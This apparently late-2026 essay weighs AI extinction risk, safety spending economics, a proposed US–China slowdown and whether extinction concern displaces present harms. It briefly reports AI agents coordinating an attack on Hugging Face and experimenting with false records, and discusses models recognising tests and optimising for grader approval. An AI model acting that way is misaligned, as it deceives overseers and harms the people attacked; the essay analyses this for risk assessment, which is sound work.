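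AI is beginning to help with alignment research. In August Anthropic described a system that searched the literature, proposed training methods, tried them and kept those that worked, without continuous human direction. The German article *Alignment sofort automatisiert* reports that the system improved results on all ten of the alignment failures it worked on. This supports the hope that AI systems can help align their successors. But each of the ten failures already had a benchmark, and the worry has always been about research whose results nobody knows how to check.

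Looking inside models may eventually provide such a check. In October Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimated that roughly 90% of neurons in one open-weight language model have one main function, if positive and negative activations are counted separately. Many researchers had thought that neurons mixed unrelated concepts and would be very hard to interpret. Some OpenAI staff greeted the result as a historic breakthrough. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi argues that it is important but does not mean that alignment will soon be solved, and Yudkowsky seems to have lowered his p(doom) only slightly. This caution seems about right, since researchers could know what most neurons represent and still be far from knowing what a model will do with power.

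### From today's models to superintelligence

The 2026 International AI Safety Report judged that AI was too weak at long-term planning, concealment and resisting shutdown for humanity to lose control of it. The report came out in February, months before the attack on Hugging Face, so the attack is a useful test of that judgement.

The agents planned better than one might have expected, keeping a complicated project going for several days by dividing the work among hundreds of them. They were much worse at hiding, since they experimented with false records but left their intentions visible in their written reasoning. They also did little to keep themselves running after the test. By the morning of 12 July many of the agents' runs had ended, including those of the attack's main coordinators, and activity against Hugging Face fell sharply. The report's conclusion therefore still looks right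 for those agents, although the margin was probably smaller than its readers would have guessed in February.

Geoffrey Irving argued in TIME in October 2026 that decisive evidence may come too late. One reason to take this seriously is that good behaviour is weak evidence when a model can recognise a test. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that a new model is optimising only for its grader's approval. If such a model and a properly aligned one would each pass a safety test 95% of the time, a pass leaves the developer's estimate at 30%. If the aligned model would pass 95% of the time but the approval-seeking model only 20%, a pass would lower the estimate to about 8%. Højmark and colleagues were trying to build a test that approval-seeking models would usually fail, but their method may not work on a model capable enough to detect that someone has altered its beliefs.

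Developers can also get evidence in time and fail to use it. The message board was first seen inside OpenAI in late May, about eight weeks before the company connected its agents to the break-in. If AI research is moving twice as fast as before, eight weeks now produce roughly as much progress as 16 weeks used to. If a future group of agents were better at hiding, its developers might not have that long.

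Sceptics could fairly object that this argument makes pessimism impossible to refute, since a pessimist can dismiss every well-behaved model as too weak to count or as pretending. But if experiments on present models can't show that superintelligence will be safe, those models' failures can't show that it will kill everyone either. Irving's argument is a reason to want more safety evidence before building much stronger systems, but it doesn't support any particular probability of extinction.

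Evidence from weaker models can also be useful. Developers could predict how a safety method will perform on the next generation before training it, then check whether they were right. Correct predictions over several generations, especially about situations unlike those in training, would be a good reason to lower an estimate of the risk, and repeated surprises would be a reason to raise it. The track record is still limited. Kutasov and colleagues saw improvements in every Claude model released since Opus 4.5, but they have no systematic evidence about how well their methods work as models become more capable.

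## Whether work on the risk is worthwhile if development goes ahead

The value of working on the risk depends on how large the risk is and how much the work can reduce it. In an invented example, three people put the risk without a slowdown at 95%, 25% and 0.1%. Each could fund the same package of safety work, such as alignment research and better security, but they disagree about how much it would achieve. In this example, a catastrophe would kill all of the roughly 8.2 billion people now alive.

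| Risk without a slowdown | Risk after safety work | Reduction | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 94% | 1 point | 82 million |
| 25% | 20% | 5 points | 410 million |
| 0.1% | 0.08% | 0.02 points | 1.64 million |

The person in the middle has the best reason to pay, because they expect the work to do five times as much as the pessimist does. The sceptic expects far less from it, but 1.64 million expected lives would still be an excellent return on most budgets. (Expected lives are lives multiplied by probability. On the pessimist's own view, there are 99 chances in 100 that the package makes no difference.)

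Suppose the same money could instead pay for a campaign that raises the chance of a slowdown by five percentage points. The pessimist thinks a slowdown would cut the risk from 95% to 50%, so the campaign would reduce the risk by 5% of that 45-point fall, or 2.25 points, compared with one point from safety work. The person in the middle thinks a slowdown would cut the risk from 25% to 10%, so the campaign would reduce it by 0.75 points, compared with five from safety work. For the sceptic, even if a slowdown removed the risk completely, the campaign would reduce it by only 0.005 points, a quarter of the reduction from safety work.

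These calculations assume that a slowdown is otherwise very unlikely, and the pessimist's choice depends heavily on how well the campaign works. If the campaign would raise the chance of a slowdown by less than about 2.2 percentage points, the pessimist too should fund safety work. Most pessimists who become convinced that development will go ahead whatever anyone does therefore have a reason to do more safety work, and only those who think such work achieves nothing have a reason to give up.

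Few people will change the risk by a whole percentage point. A researcher who lowered it by a ten-thousandth of a point would still save 8,200 expected lives. But nobody can measure an effect that small or even be sure it is beneficial, since some safety work makes AI more useful, which speeds up development.

### What economists would spend

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, at first thought that how much to spend on reducing AI's existential risk was too open-ended a question for standard economics. He changed his mind after Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), he notes that US agencies value a life at around $10 million when they set safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to an average American,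 more than a year's GDP per person.

His condition for the best level of spending has three parts:

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

Here s is the share of GDP that society spends on reducing the risk, δ is the size of the risk, and v is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. η measures tractability, as the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones first tries cautious values of η = 0.01, δ = 1% and v = 180. These multiply to 0.018, so society should spend about 1.8% of GDP.

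His full model gives a much larger budget. In the baseline, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone after ten years, and unlimited spending could remove half of that risk. Spending equal to one year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. On those assumptions, the best budget is 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which leaves a risk of 0.67%. The budget falls to 8.3% if the initial risk is 0.5%, and to 7.2% if the same money removes only a fifth of the removable risk. These figures leave out future generations, and counting one the same size as the present population raises the baseline budget to 29.5%.

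Jones then ran 10 million simulations, varying the risk between 0% and 2% and the effectiveness of spending over a wide range. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP. In 33% of the runs, however, it was zero, because the risk was very small, the spending did too little, or both. Either a baseline risk of 0.1% or spending that works only a fifth as well as in the baseline is enough to produce this result.

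This seems to conflict with the table, where a sceptic who also started at 0.1% had good reason to pay for safety work. The results differ because Jones assumes that no safety work is unusually good value. In his baseline, spending 1% of GDP every year for ten years removes only about 7% of the removable risk. For the United States, that is nearly $300 billion a year. A sceptic should refuse to pay that much for such a small reduction, but could still support a few hundred researchers with a cheap and promising idea. Nobody knows how much risk either budget would remove, and Jones chose his effectiveness figures without data on what safety spending has achieved. His calculation is good evidence that a 1% risk deserves far more money than it gets, if the money is reasonably effective at reducing the risk.

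Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask what a planner acting for all humanity would pay to remove the risk. To avoid a 10% chance of extinction at the moment of an AI takeover, their planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year forever. The planner would still give up about a quarter if AI had only a 1% chance of being misaligned from the start and a 1% chance of going wrong 50 years later. They compare this with an estimate that the world spent around $50 million on reducing catastrophic AI risks in 2020, and call the underinvestment "colossal".

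Their conclusion is probably right, but these figures don't establish it. They estimate how much it would be worth paying for a guaranteed result, which nobody can offer. A patient might pay everything they own for a certain cure and still be wise to refuse a treatment that hardly ever works. Jones's model is more useful for choosing a budget because it includes the chance that the money achieves little.

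### How much risk growth could justify

Safety spending is worthwhile even for people who want AI built, but they also have to decide how much risk to accept. Jones studied this earlier, in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). He supposes that AI would raise economic growth from 2% to 10% a year, with a one-time chance of killing everyone. Society should accept the gamble if the risk is below

δ* = 1 − U₀ / U₁

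where U₀ is total wellbeing without AI and U₁ is total wellbeing with AI if everyone survives. If success would make U₁ twice as large as U₀, society should accept a risk of up to 50%.

The result depends mostly on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as people get richer, which economists represent with a number, γ. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. When γ is 2 or 3, wellbeing approaches a ceiling, however rich people become.

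| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth, and AI halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Economists more often use the higher values of γ, and Jones finds the results for infinite consumption at the lowest value unappealing. When γ is 2 or 3, more wealth justifies only a small risk. Longer life justifies a much larger risk, because people tire of extra consumption faster than they tire of being alive. In the last column, where AI raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, a society that cares about living longer would accept a risk of more than one in four.

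In a simpler version of the model, AI brings 10% annual growth but adds a risk of extinction each year society uses it. With γ at 1 and a risk of 1% a year, the best choice is to keep using AI for 40 years. Over that time, consumption rises 55-fold and the cumulative chance of extinction reaches one in three. If the risk is 2% a year, the best choice is to stop immediately. Hardly anyone estimates p(doom) precisely enough to tell these cases apart.

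Growiec and Prettner are far more cautious. They assume that growth can explode only after an AI takeover, since slow human decisions would otherwise hold the economy back. With γ at 1.5, a 3% discount rate and growth of 30% a year, their planner would accept an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28%. The planner would accept certain extinction only if it came at least 196 years after the takeover. But with γ at 1, the acceptable immediate risk rises to 45%.

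Much of the gap between these results and Jones's comes from the models' different assumptions about how well off people already are. At a γ of 2, Jones's numbers imply that an average American has about 86% of the wellbeing that unlimited wealth could provide. Growiec and Prettner's results at 1.5 imply that people today have more than 99% of it. If so, growth could add almost nothing and would not be worth any risk, but the 99% figure seems hard to believe when there is so much poverty. Their 0.28% is therefore weak support for a strict limit, though Jones's 2–5% is also far below the risk many people expect if development does not slow down.

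Both analyses mostly treat AI as something to accept or refuse. Houlden's extension of Jones's model in *The AI Dilemma* adds the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer. A coding error had hidden some of the results, and the corrected version shows that a pause is best in some cases.

### Thorstad's objection to astronomical stakes

Jones's baseline counts only people alive now. Philosophers such as Toby Ord and William MacAskill emphasise the trillions of people who might live later. On that view, extinction would be so great a loss that even a tiny reduction in the risk seems worth more than almost any other use of money.

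David Thorstad, who gave the lowest estimate among the reviewers of Carlsmith's argument, objects that this argument leaves out the risks of later centuries. If every century carries a 20% risk of extinction, humanity can expect to survive only about four more centuries, so preventing extinction now protects quite a short future. Removing this century's risk altogether would add one century on average. It would add the same amount if the risk were 1% per century, because the smaller reduction would protect a longer future. A higher risk in every century therefore does not by itself make work on preventing extinction more valuable.

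The usual reply is that humanity may be passing through an unusually dangerous period. If the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every later one, removing this century's risk adds 200 centuries to humanity's future on average. A well-aligned superintelligence might lower later risk that much by designing vaccines or preventing wars. It might also create new dangers, and Thorstad doubts that anyone has given a good reason to expect lasting safety. His objection seems right as a warning against treating a small probability multiplied by trillions of lives as decisive.

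Shulman and Thornley avoid the problem by leaving out the distant future. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes. They add that democratic governments could not act on the argument from trillions of future lives, because it would demand extreme sacrifices from people alive today.

This reply still holds only if the probability isn't negligible. Thorstad's estimate was one in five million. If the catastrophe killed everyone, eliminating that risk would save 1,640 expected lives, worth about $16 billion at the American valuation. That might justify a modest research programme, but not spending several per cent of GDP.

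### Going ahead for the sake of people alive now

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. About 170,000 people die every day while researchers wait for AI to become safer, and he thinks a superintelligence could cure most of what kills them, including ageing.

His simplest model asks only how long people now alive can expect to live. Without superintelligence, they have 40 years left on average. With it, medicine might keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, which corresponds to about 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy whenever

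(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. If success added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

Bostrom doesn't conclude that anyone should accept a 97% risk. He notes that few people would take a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately, and his later models account for this reluctance. In the basic model, about 2.5% of people die in each year of waiting, so another year is worthwhile only if it improves the odds of survival by roughly the same proportion. The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* show how much the best delay depends on the pace of safety research. If research reduces the danger by 10% a year, the best delay is about eight months when the initial risk is 20%, and more than nine years when it is 50%. If research reduces it by only 1% a year, the best choice at either level of initial risk is to launch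 immediately, because waiting reduces the danger so little.

In many cases, Bostrom would prefer that developers reach human-level AI quickly and then pause for a few months or years before using it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study the real system. Companies would have to be willing to pause when competition might be most intense. Christiano expects progress to be fastest at roughly that point, so a company might have to give up an enormous advantage to wait even six months.

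In *full speed ahead*, Häggström finds accelerating AI development abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom's paper leaves out future generations, as he acknowledges, and most people care about what happens after their own deaths. It also assumes that superintelligence is the main route to much longer lives. If ordinary medicine or weaker AI could slow ageing, people could reasonably wait longer for superintelligence, as Bostrom's own models confirm. He says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

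Even someone who accepts his basic model has a strong reason to fund safety work. Each percentage point of risk removed adds 14 years, one per cent of 1,400, to the life expectancy of every person alive. Safety work that doesn't delay the launch brings this benefit without the deaths that would occur during a wait. The case for going ahead is therefore about how long to wait, and it makes careful preparation look more valuable.

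### China, and whether anything can stop AI

The most common reason people in the United States give for refusing to slow down is that China would not. If the United States stopped alone, it could give China a dangerous strategic advantage without preventing anyone else from building superintelligence. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* also argues that authoritarian countries would probably control more of the future if a long delay made AI arrive later. These risks are serious for someone who thinks developers will probably keep control of their AI, because it then matters a great deal who the developers are.

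They matter less to someone who expects the AI to escape control. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, interviewed by the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez in Rodriguez and Cox (2026), says that nuclear weapons are very unlikely to turn on the country that owns them, but he thinks AI systems built under current conditions more likely than not would. He also argues that Chinese progress largely follows American progress, so slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it.

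China's lag weakens the case against a short American slowdown, but a slowdown lasting years would probably still need an agreement, as Lifland concluded. Rivalry also does not reduce the value of alignment research or security, and a country that intends to win the race has good reason to want its systems to obey it.

The economist Tyler Cowen thinks the question of whether to slow AI down has little practical importance. A friend had asked him what could stop or significantly slow AI, and he answered "Not much" in The Free Press in 2026. He thinks economic and political conditions might change the exact speed, and some AI companies might go bankrupt. But he expects the foundations of AI to survive a crash, just as Amazon and Google kept growing after the dot-com crash.

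This is a good argument against expecting a financial crisis to slow AI development the way a treaty would. It is less convincing about governments, which could deliberately restrict AI by controlling the few factories that make advanced chips. If Cowen is still right, campaigns for a slowdown will achieve very little, and even the pessimist in the first example should put the money into safety work.

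### Plan A and the other 80 to 95%

The most detailed proposal for a slowdown is *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. Like the group's earlier *AI 2027*, it is a scenario, but the group presents it as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains how the deal could work without trust. Both countries would control the supply of new chips and trace existing ones through sales records and the high power demands of data centres. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that this would find 98.5% of existing chips. The chips would go to licensed sites that the other country could inspect. Companies would publish their research methods, and both countries would raise a limit on AI capabilities at the same pace. In the mid-2030s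 they would pause at systems about as able as the best human experts, and use millions of them to work on alignment under heavy guard. If the deal collapsed, governments would destroy the data centres built since it began, so that nobody could restart the race with far more computing power than before.

Alexander, who helped write the plan, gives several reasons not to wait much longer than this. The deal might collapse, as earlier arms control agreements did. The START treaties between the United States and Russia lasted a few decades, but the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. A secret project might also be able to build something dangerous with the missing 1.5% of chips, though by the plan's calculations this would take more than ten years. Better chips and algorithms would also make dangerous AI steadily easier to build. A commenter on the project's announcement thinks the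 plan could fail much sooner if a researcher published a method efficient enough to run on modest hardware. According to another comment, the plan does include measures to slow research on algorithms. These help, but governments would find ideas harder to inspect than data centres.

Plan A would also avoid some of the deaths that worry Bostrom. In his basic model, about 22% of people now alive would die during a ten-year wait, before superintelligence could help them. Waiting that long to lower the risk to 15% is then worthwhile only if the risk of launching at once is above roughly a third. But in the Plan A scenario, AI cures diseases in the 2030s, while the pause is in force. If that kept most people alive, the wait would be worthwhile at a much lower initial risk, approaching 15%. The economy would also grow quickly despite the slowdown, by about 85% a year by 2032–33.

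The authors give Plan A, or something like it, only a 5–20% chance of happening. Even if it happens, Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15%, which he compares to playing Russian roulette with everyone. He supports the plan because he considers every alternative worse. He also says alignment will not be solved in time.

Kokotajlo's estimates are a strong argument for preparing for a world without Plan A, although the 80–95% chance that the plan doesn't happen includes some other kinds of slowdown. Suppose the risk is 60% without the plan and 15% with it. Raising the plan's chance by one percentage point would reduce the overall risk by 0.45 points, saving about 37 million lives in expectation. If the plan has a 12.5% chance, safety work that cut the 60% to 59.5% would save almost as many. So even people who share Kokotajlo's pessimism should not abandon safety work unless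 they think it can't cut the risk by half a point, or that the same effort would achieve much more if spent on the plan.

Some preparations are useful whether or not development slows down. Kokotajlo recommends chip tracking, protection for whistleblowers and more AI expertise inside government, all of which would help governments respond to an emergency even if they never sign a treaty. He also wants engineers to develop devices that can verify what a data centre is doing, which would take one or two years. Alexander cites Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens in a crisis and follows whatever plan is available. A frightening accident might make governments willing to act, but they could use the devices right away only if engineers had already built them.

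Preparing for no slowdown also affects which safety work to choose, because there may be little time. Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028. In that case, a training programme whose graduates start work in 2031 would be too late, whereas better security at the leading companies could help within months. Forethought notes that fewer people prepare for such short timelines and that a takeover is more likely in them, which are both reasons to focus on them. But if AI takes longer, people will have more time to build up money and expertise, and they will understand the problem better when they use them. Someone unsure of the date could reasonably divide their effort, putting more into work that helps soon if they think a slowdown is unlikely.

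## Whether concern about extinction crowds out other harms

Work on extinction risk could displace work on harms that AI is already causing, such as job loss, bias, surveillance and fraud. Many critics think it does, and the alarm after Coxon's resignation gave them new reason to complain. The L.A. Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) argues that warnings of extinction distract from job losses and environmental damage from data centres. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, accepts that AI poses many real risks but thinks the constant focus on the end of the world has made matters worse.

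The available experiments suggest that people who read about extinction don't stop worrying about present harms. There is much less evidence on whether concern about extinction leads legislators and funders to neglect those harms.

### The case that extinction is a distraction

Present harms have identifiable victims. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, points to a public database of more than 1,600 AI incidents. In one case, scammers used deepfakes of the Canadian prime minister to cheat an 86-year-old woman out of nearly $1 million. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* suggests that such cases might get overlooked because institutions have limited attention and people take cues from one another about what deserves it.

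*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) argues that the usual definition of safety determines whose suffering counts as a catastrophe and whose counts only as bias. AI companies' safety frameworks set thresholds for dangers such as biological weapons, hacking and loss of control. Most have no threshold for a model that systematically disadvantages Black people in housing or employment. These frameworks influence which tests companies build, and the tests influence which research gets funded and published. Present harms could therefore get less attention even if nobody meant to neglect them.

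*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that if safety means only preventing future catastrophes, policymakers will leave experts on present harms out of the discussion unless those experts show that their work also prevents catastrophes. Companies could then talk about safety while resisting effective regulation.

Whether shifting attention to extinction is a mistake depends partly on how large the risk is. Someone who puts it at 25% could think it sensible to move some money from work on bias to work on extinction, while someone who puts it at 0.01% would probably call the same decision a distraction. Silva quotes Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, who said in 2023 that other issues cease to matter once everyone is extinct. That is true, but a 25% risk still leaves a 75% chance that people will go on living with the other harms.

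Concern about extinction could draw public attention, policymakers' time or research funding away from present harms. Each possibility needs separate evidence, because voters can worry about both problems at once, but a grant-maker can't spend the same money on both.

### Public concern

The most direct test concerns public opinion. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. The participants were 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Each sample was balanced for ideology and gender.

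In each experiment, one group read five headlines, with short introductory texts, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read five about immediate harms or five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that they would differ between groups in content but not in style.

Participants then rated possible outcomes on up to three measures. "Capability" was how likely they thought AI was to cause an outcome or be able to cause it. "Likelihood" was the chance of the outcome within ten years, and "impact" was how significant it would be if it happened. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed these ratings. The adjusted p-values allow for the number of hypotheses tested, and researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as statistically significant.

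| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability: existential harm | first | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| Capability: existential harm | third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Capability: existential harm | third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability: immediate harm | first | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| Capability: immediate harm | third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
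| Capability: immediate harm | third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood: immediate harm | second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood: immediate harm | third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact: immediate harm | second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact: immediate harm | third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people more worried about existential harm, but there is no consistent sign that they made people less worried about immediate harm. In the first experiment, they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harm. Only the fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment looks like distraction, but it narrowly missed significance and did not recur in the larger third experiment. Participants in the third experiment also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

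This is good evidence against a simple form of the distraction claim, but reading five headlines is very different from living through months of alarming news. Participants also rated each harm separately, so they could give every harm a high score. A ranking would be a better test of whether harms compete for attention. Hoes and Gilardi collected some rankings in the first two experiments but used the ratings to test the distraction claim.

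The experiments also did not measure what editors cover, how legislators spend their time or where foundations send their money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people see AI, likewise concludes that the results are evidence against individuals being distracted but leave these institutional questions open.

Polls from September 2026 show what people thought after much more news about extinction. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned about a threat to human survival, but they were much more worried about people using AI to harm others. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans were also concerned about AI taking jobs. Neither poll shows what people would have thought without the news, but they clearly still worried about other harms.

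### Policymakers' time

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) found little sign that extinction warnings had led politicians to concentrate on future AI. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on present problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job displacement. Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which has an interest in rejecting the claim that extinction warnings distract from present harms, but these examples are easy to check.

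They are also getting old. Silva cites the frontier AI laws that California and New York adopted in 2025 as signs that political attention has moved away from present harms. Attention at international meetings may have moved further. At the 2023 AI safety summit in Britain, three of the four discussions about risks covered subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers said that existing international and national processes were better suited to problems such as bias and misinformation.

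After Coxon's post, American politicians rushed to propose laws, but by late September little federal action had followed, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Even a bill that doesn't pass can take up hearings and staff time that could have gone to other AI harms. But some of that time might otherwise have gone to subjects unrelated to AI, and a senator who starts reading about AI out of concern about extinction may end up supporting a bill on fraud too. Lists of laws aren't enough to tell which effect is larger. A better study would compare the hours that committees and their staff spent on each kind of harm before and after September 2026.

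The gap in company frameworks is probably the best evidence of neglect, though not every framework has it. Silva notes that NVIDIA's covers "unlawful discrimination at scale" and that such cases go to an independent ethics committee. Companies can also deal with bias outside these frameworks. In February 2024, Google took Gemini's image generator offline after it produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures. Swoboda and colleagues use this example to show that companies still have commercial reasons to care about present harms.

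### Research and funding

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) describes the distraction claim as one about limited talent and funding as well as attention. Published papers give some idea of how talent is divided between safety and ethics. Silva used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences by their titles and abstracts. Safety papers rose from 34 (0.5% of the total) in 2020 to 1,282 (6.4%) in 2025. Ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213 and stayed at roughly 5–7% of the total, although their share at the main machine-learning and language conferences fell to 4.2%.

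Ethics research therefore nearly quadrupled while safety research overtook it. Ethics research might have grown faster if safety had attracted fewer researchers, but the paper counts can't show whether it would have. The growth of safety research also can't be attributed to fear of extinction alone. About 72% of the safety papers were on interpretability, alignment training or red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), all of which can also help a company sell a more reliable product. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers were mainly about AI control, deception by models, tests for dangerous capabilities or biological risk.

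The data do support the complaint that safety researchers rarely study who gets hurt. Only 11% of safety abstracts mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics abstracts. Eight safety abstracts mention race, and none mentions Black communities by name. The gap is partly due to classification, since Silva usually counts work on social bias in language models as ethics. But Silva recorded the abstracts' vocabulary separately, and it shows the same divide. Only three of the 254 papers that focus on race describe racial harm as a safety problem.

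There is less evidence about funding. In August 2023, a few months after extinction warnings first received wide news coverage, the Ford Foundation gave $1.33 million over three years to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against bias in AI. The foundation's 2021 grant to the group had been $570,000 over five years. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on present harms. These figures make a sudden collapse in funding look unlikely, but they are weak evidence about the following three years. Whether extinction risk draws money away from present harms also depends on where that money would otherwise have gone, because a donor who stopped giving to AI safety might fund malaria prevention instead of work on algorithmic bias.

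### What leaders in existential-risk work want funded

If a high p(doom) left no room for other concerns, this should be clearest among people who work on existential risk. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting for leaders in the field, surveyed attendees and published the answers of the 59 who agreed. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%.

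Respondents also rated whether their community should devote more or fewer resources to various risks, from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). They most clearly favoured more work on AI-enabled human takeover, in which people use AI to seize lasting power. It scored +0.78, and 43 of the 59 (73%) wanted more resources for it. AI takeover by misaligned systems, the danger behind most high estimates of extinction risk, scored −0.14.

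Respondents who expected AI to be able to automate over 90% of jobs by 2032 leaned towards spending more on addressing misaligned AI, while those who expected this later leaned substantially towards spending less. When asked which kinds of work most needed significantly more money, respondents favoured advocacy, policy and governance, and only 15% chose technical safety research.

The sample is a weak basis for claims about the whole field. A critic objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of views, and had included essays recommending more work on human takeover in the reading list. The critic argued that presenting the result as agreement among leaders amplified one group's views. An organiser replied that attendees' votes had also helped determine which essays were prominent, and that many attendees had probably answered before reading them. Other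 commenters noted that people who focus on present harms are unlikely to attend such a meeting.

The question about resources was also ambiguous. Someone who wanted the whole field to grow could answer "more" for every risk, but someone who assumed a fixed budget had to answer "less" for at least one. A slightly negative score for misaligned AI may therefore mean only that respondents thought other risks were more neglected, even if they considered misalignment important.

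These leaders clearly don't think only about misaligned AI. But the alternatives they favoured are also vast and mostly in the future, so their answers do little to reassure someone worried about biased hiring software.

### What AI researchers worry about most

AI researchers as a whole have a much wider range of concerns. Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) was one of several reports in April to publicise the 3% figure, which comes from *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026). For that paper, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues surveyed more than 4,000 researchers in June and July 2024, with a response rate of 7.6%. They asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted 3,718 written answers by hand. The table gives some of the results.

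| Main worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Effect on jobs | 7.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Privacy | 4.0% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Power concentration | 3.9% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Environmental damage | 1.3% |
| Human disempowerment | 1.0% |
| Fraud | 0.9% |

About 3% of the researchers surveyed worry about existential risk more than anything else, but many of the others may worry about it too, so the headline about the apocalypse is misleading. No single concern reached 11%, and bias was only about one percentage point ahead of existential risk. Karanam, who sorted most of the answers, also warns in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about controlling or aligning future AI. Adding alignment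 and disempowerment to existential risk gives at most 8.4%, close to the figure for misinformation, though some of those answers were about much smaller dangers.

The result is also compatible with the AI Impacts surveys, in which many researchers gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. A researcher can think a catastrophe has a 10% chance and still worry most about job losses that seem nearly certain. The samples were different, and all these answers predate the alarming events of 2026, so the ranking may have changed.

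O'Donovan and colleagues also found that 5% of researchers who thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not think so. The first group was also more likely to name privacy (5% compared with 2%), so belief in very powerful AI went with more concern about at least one present harm. They named hype much less often (2% compared with 10%).

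None of these surveys asked people for both a p(doom) and a ranking of present harms, so the link between the two remains uncertain. On this evidence, a person's p(doom) seems a poor guide to whether they care about bias, privacy or jobs. It probably has more influence on what they work on and fund, where choosing one problem leaves less time or money for another.

### Measures that serve both

Some measures reduce both present harms and the risk of catastrophe, and they don't depend on a slowdown. An opinion piece in TIME recommends human oversight of critical decisions and independent audits, which have already exposed bias in facial recognition and might also catch a model evading human control. Technical research overlaps too. *Mind the Gap!* pairs ethics researchers' work on transparency with safety researchers' work on interpretability, and accountability with scalable oversight, because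 both fields need to understand and supervise complex systems.

Other measures help with only one problem. Removing biased material from training data could make a model fairer without making a takeover less likely, and protecting a model from theft doesn't help someone it wrongly refuses a loan. Safety measures can even harm people now. Silva cites studies in which filters for toxic language and alignment training harmed some racial groups, especially speakers of African American English. An auditor who checked only whether a filter blocked dangerous material would miss this harm, so a shared audit also has to test how the filter treats different groups of users.

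## How each position ranks market concentration

Market concentration means a few firms hold most of a market. Unlike bias or fraud, it could get worse because of efforts to prevent extinction. If the leading AI companies agree to slow down, or governments adopt rules that only rich companies can afford to follow, today's leaders may stay ahead for years. Whether the extra safety is worth that depends heavily on how large a person thinks the extinction risk is.

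### Chips, computing power and models

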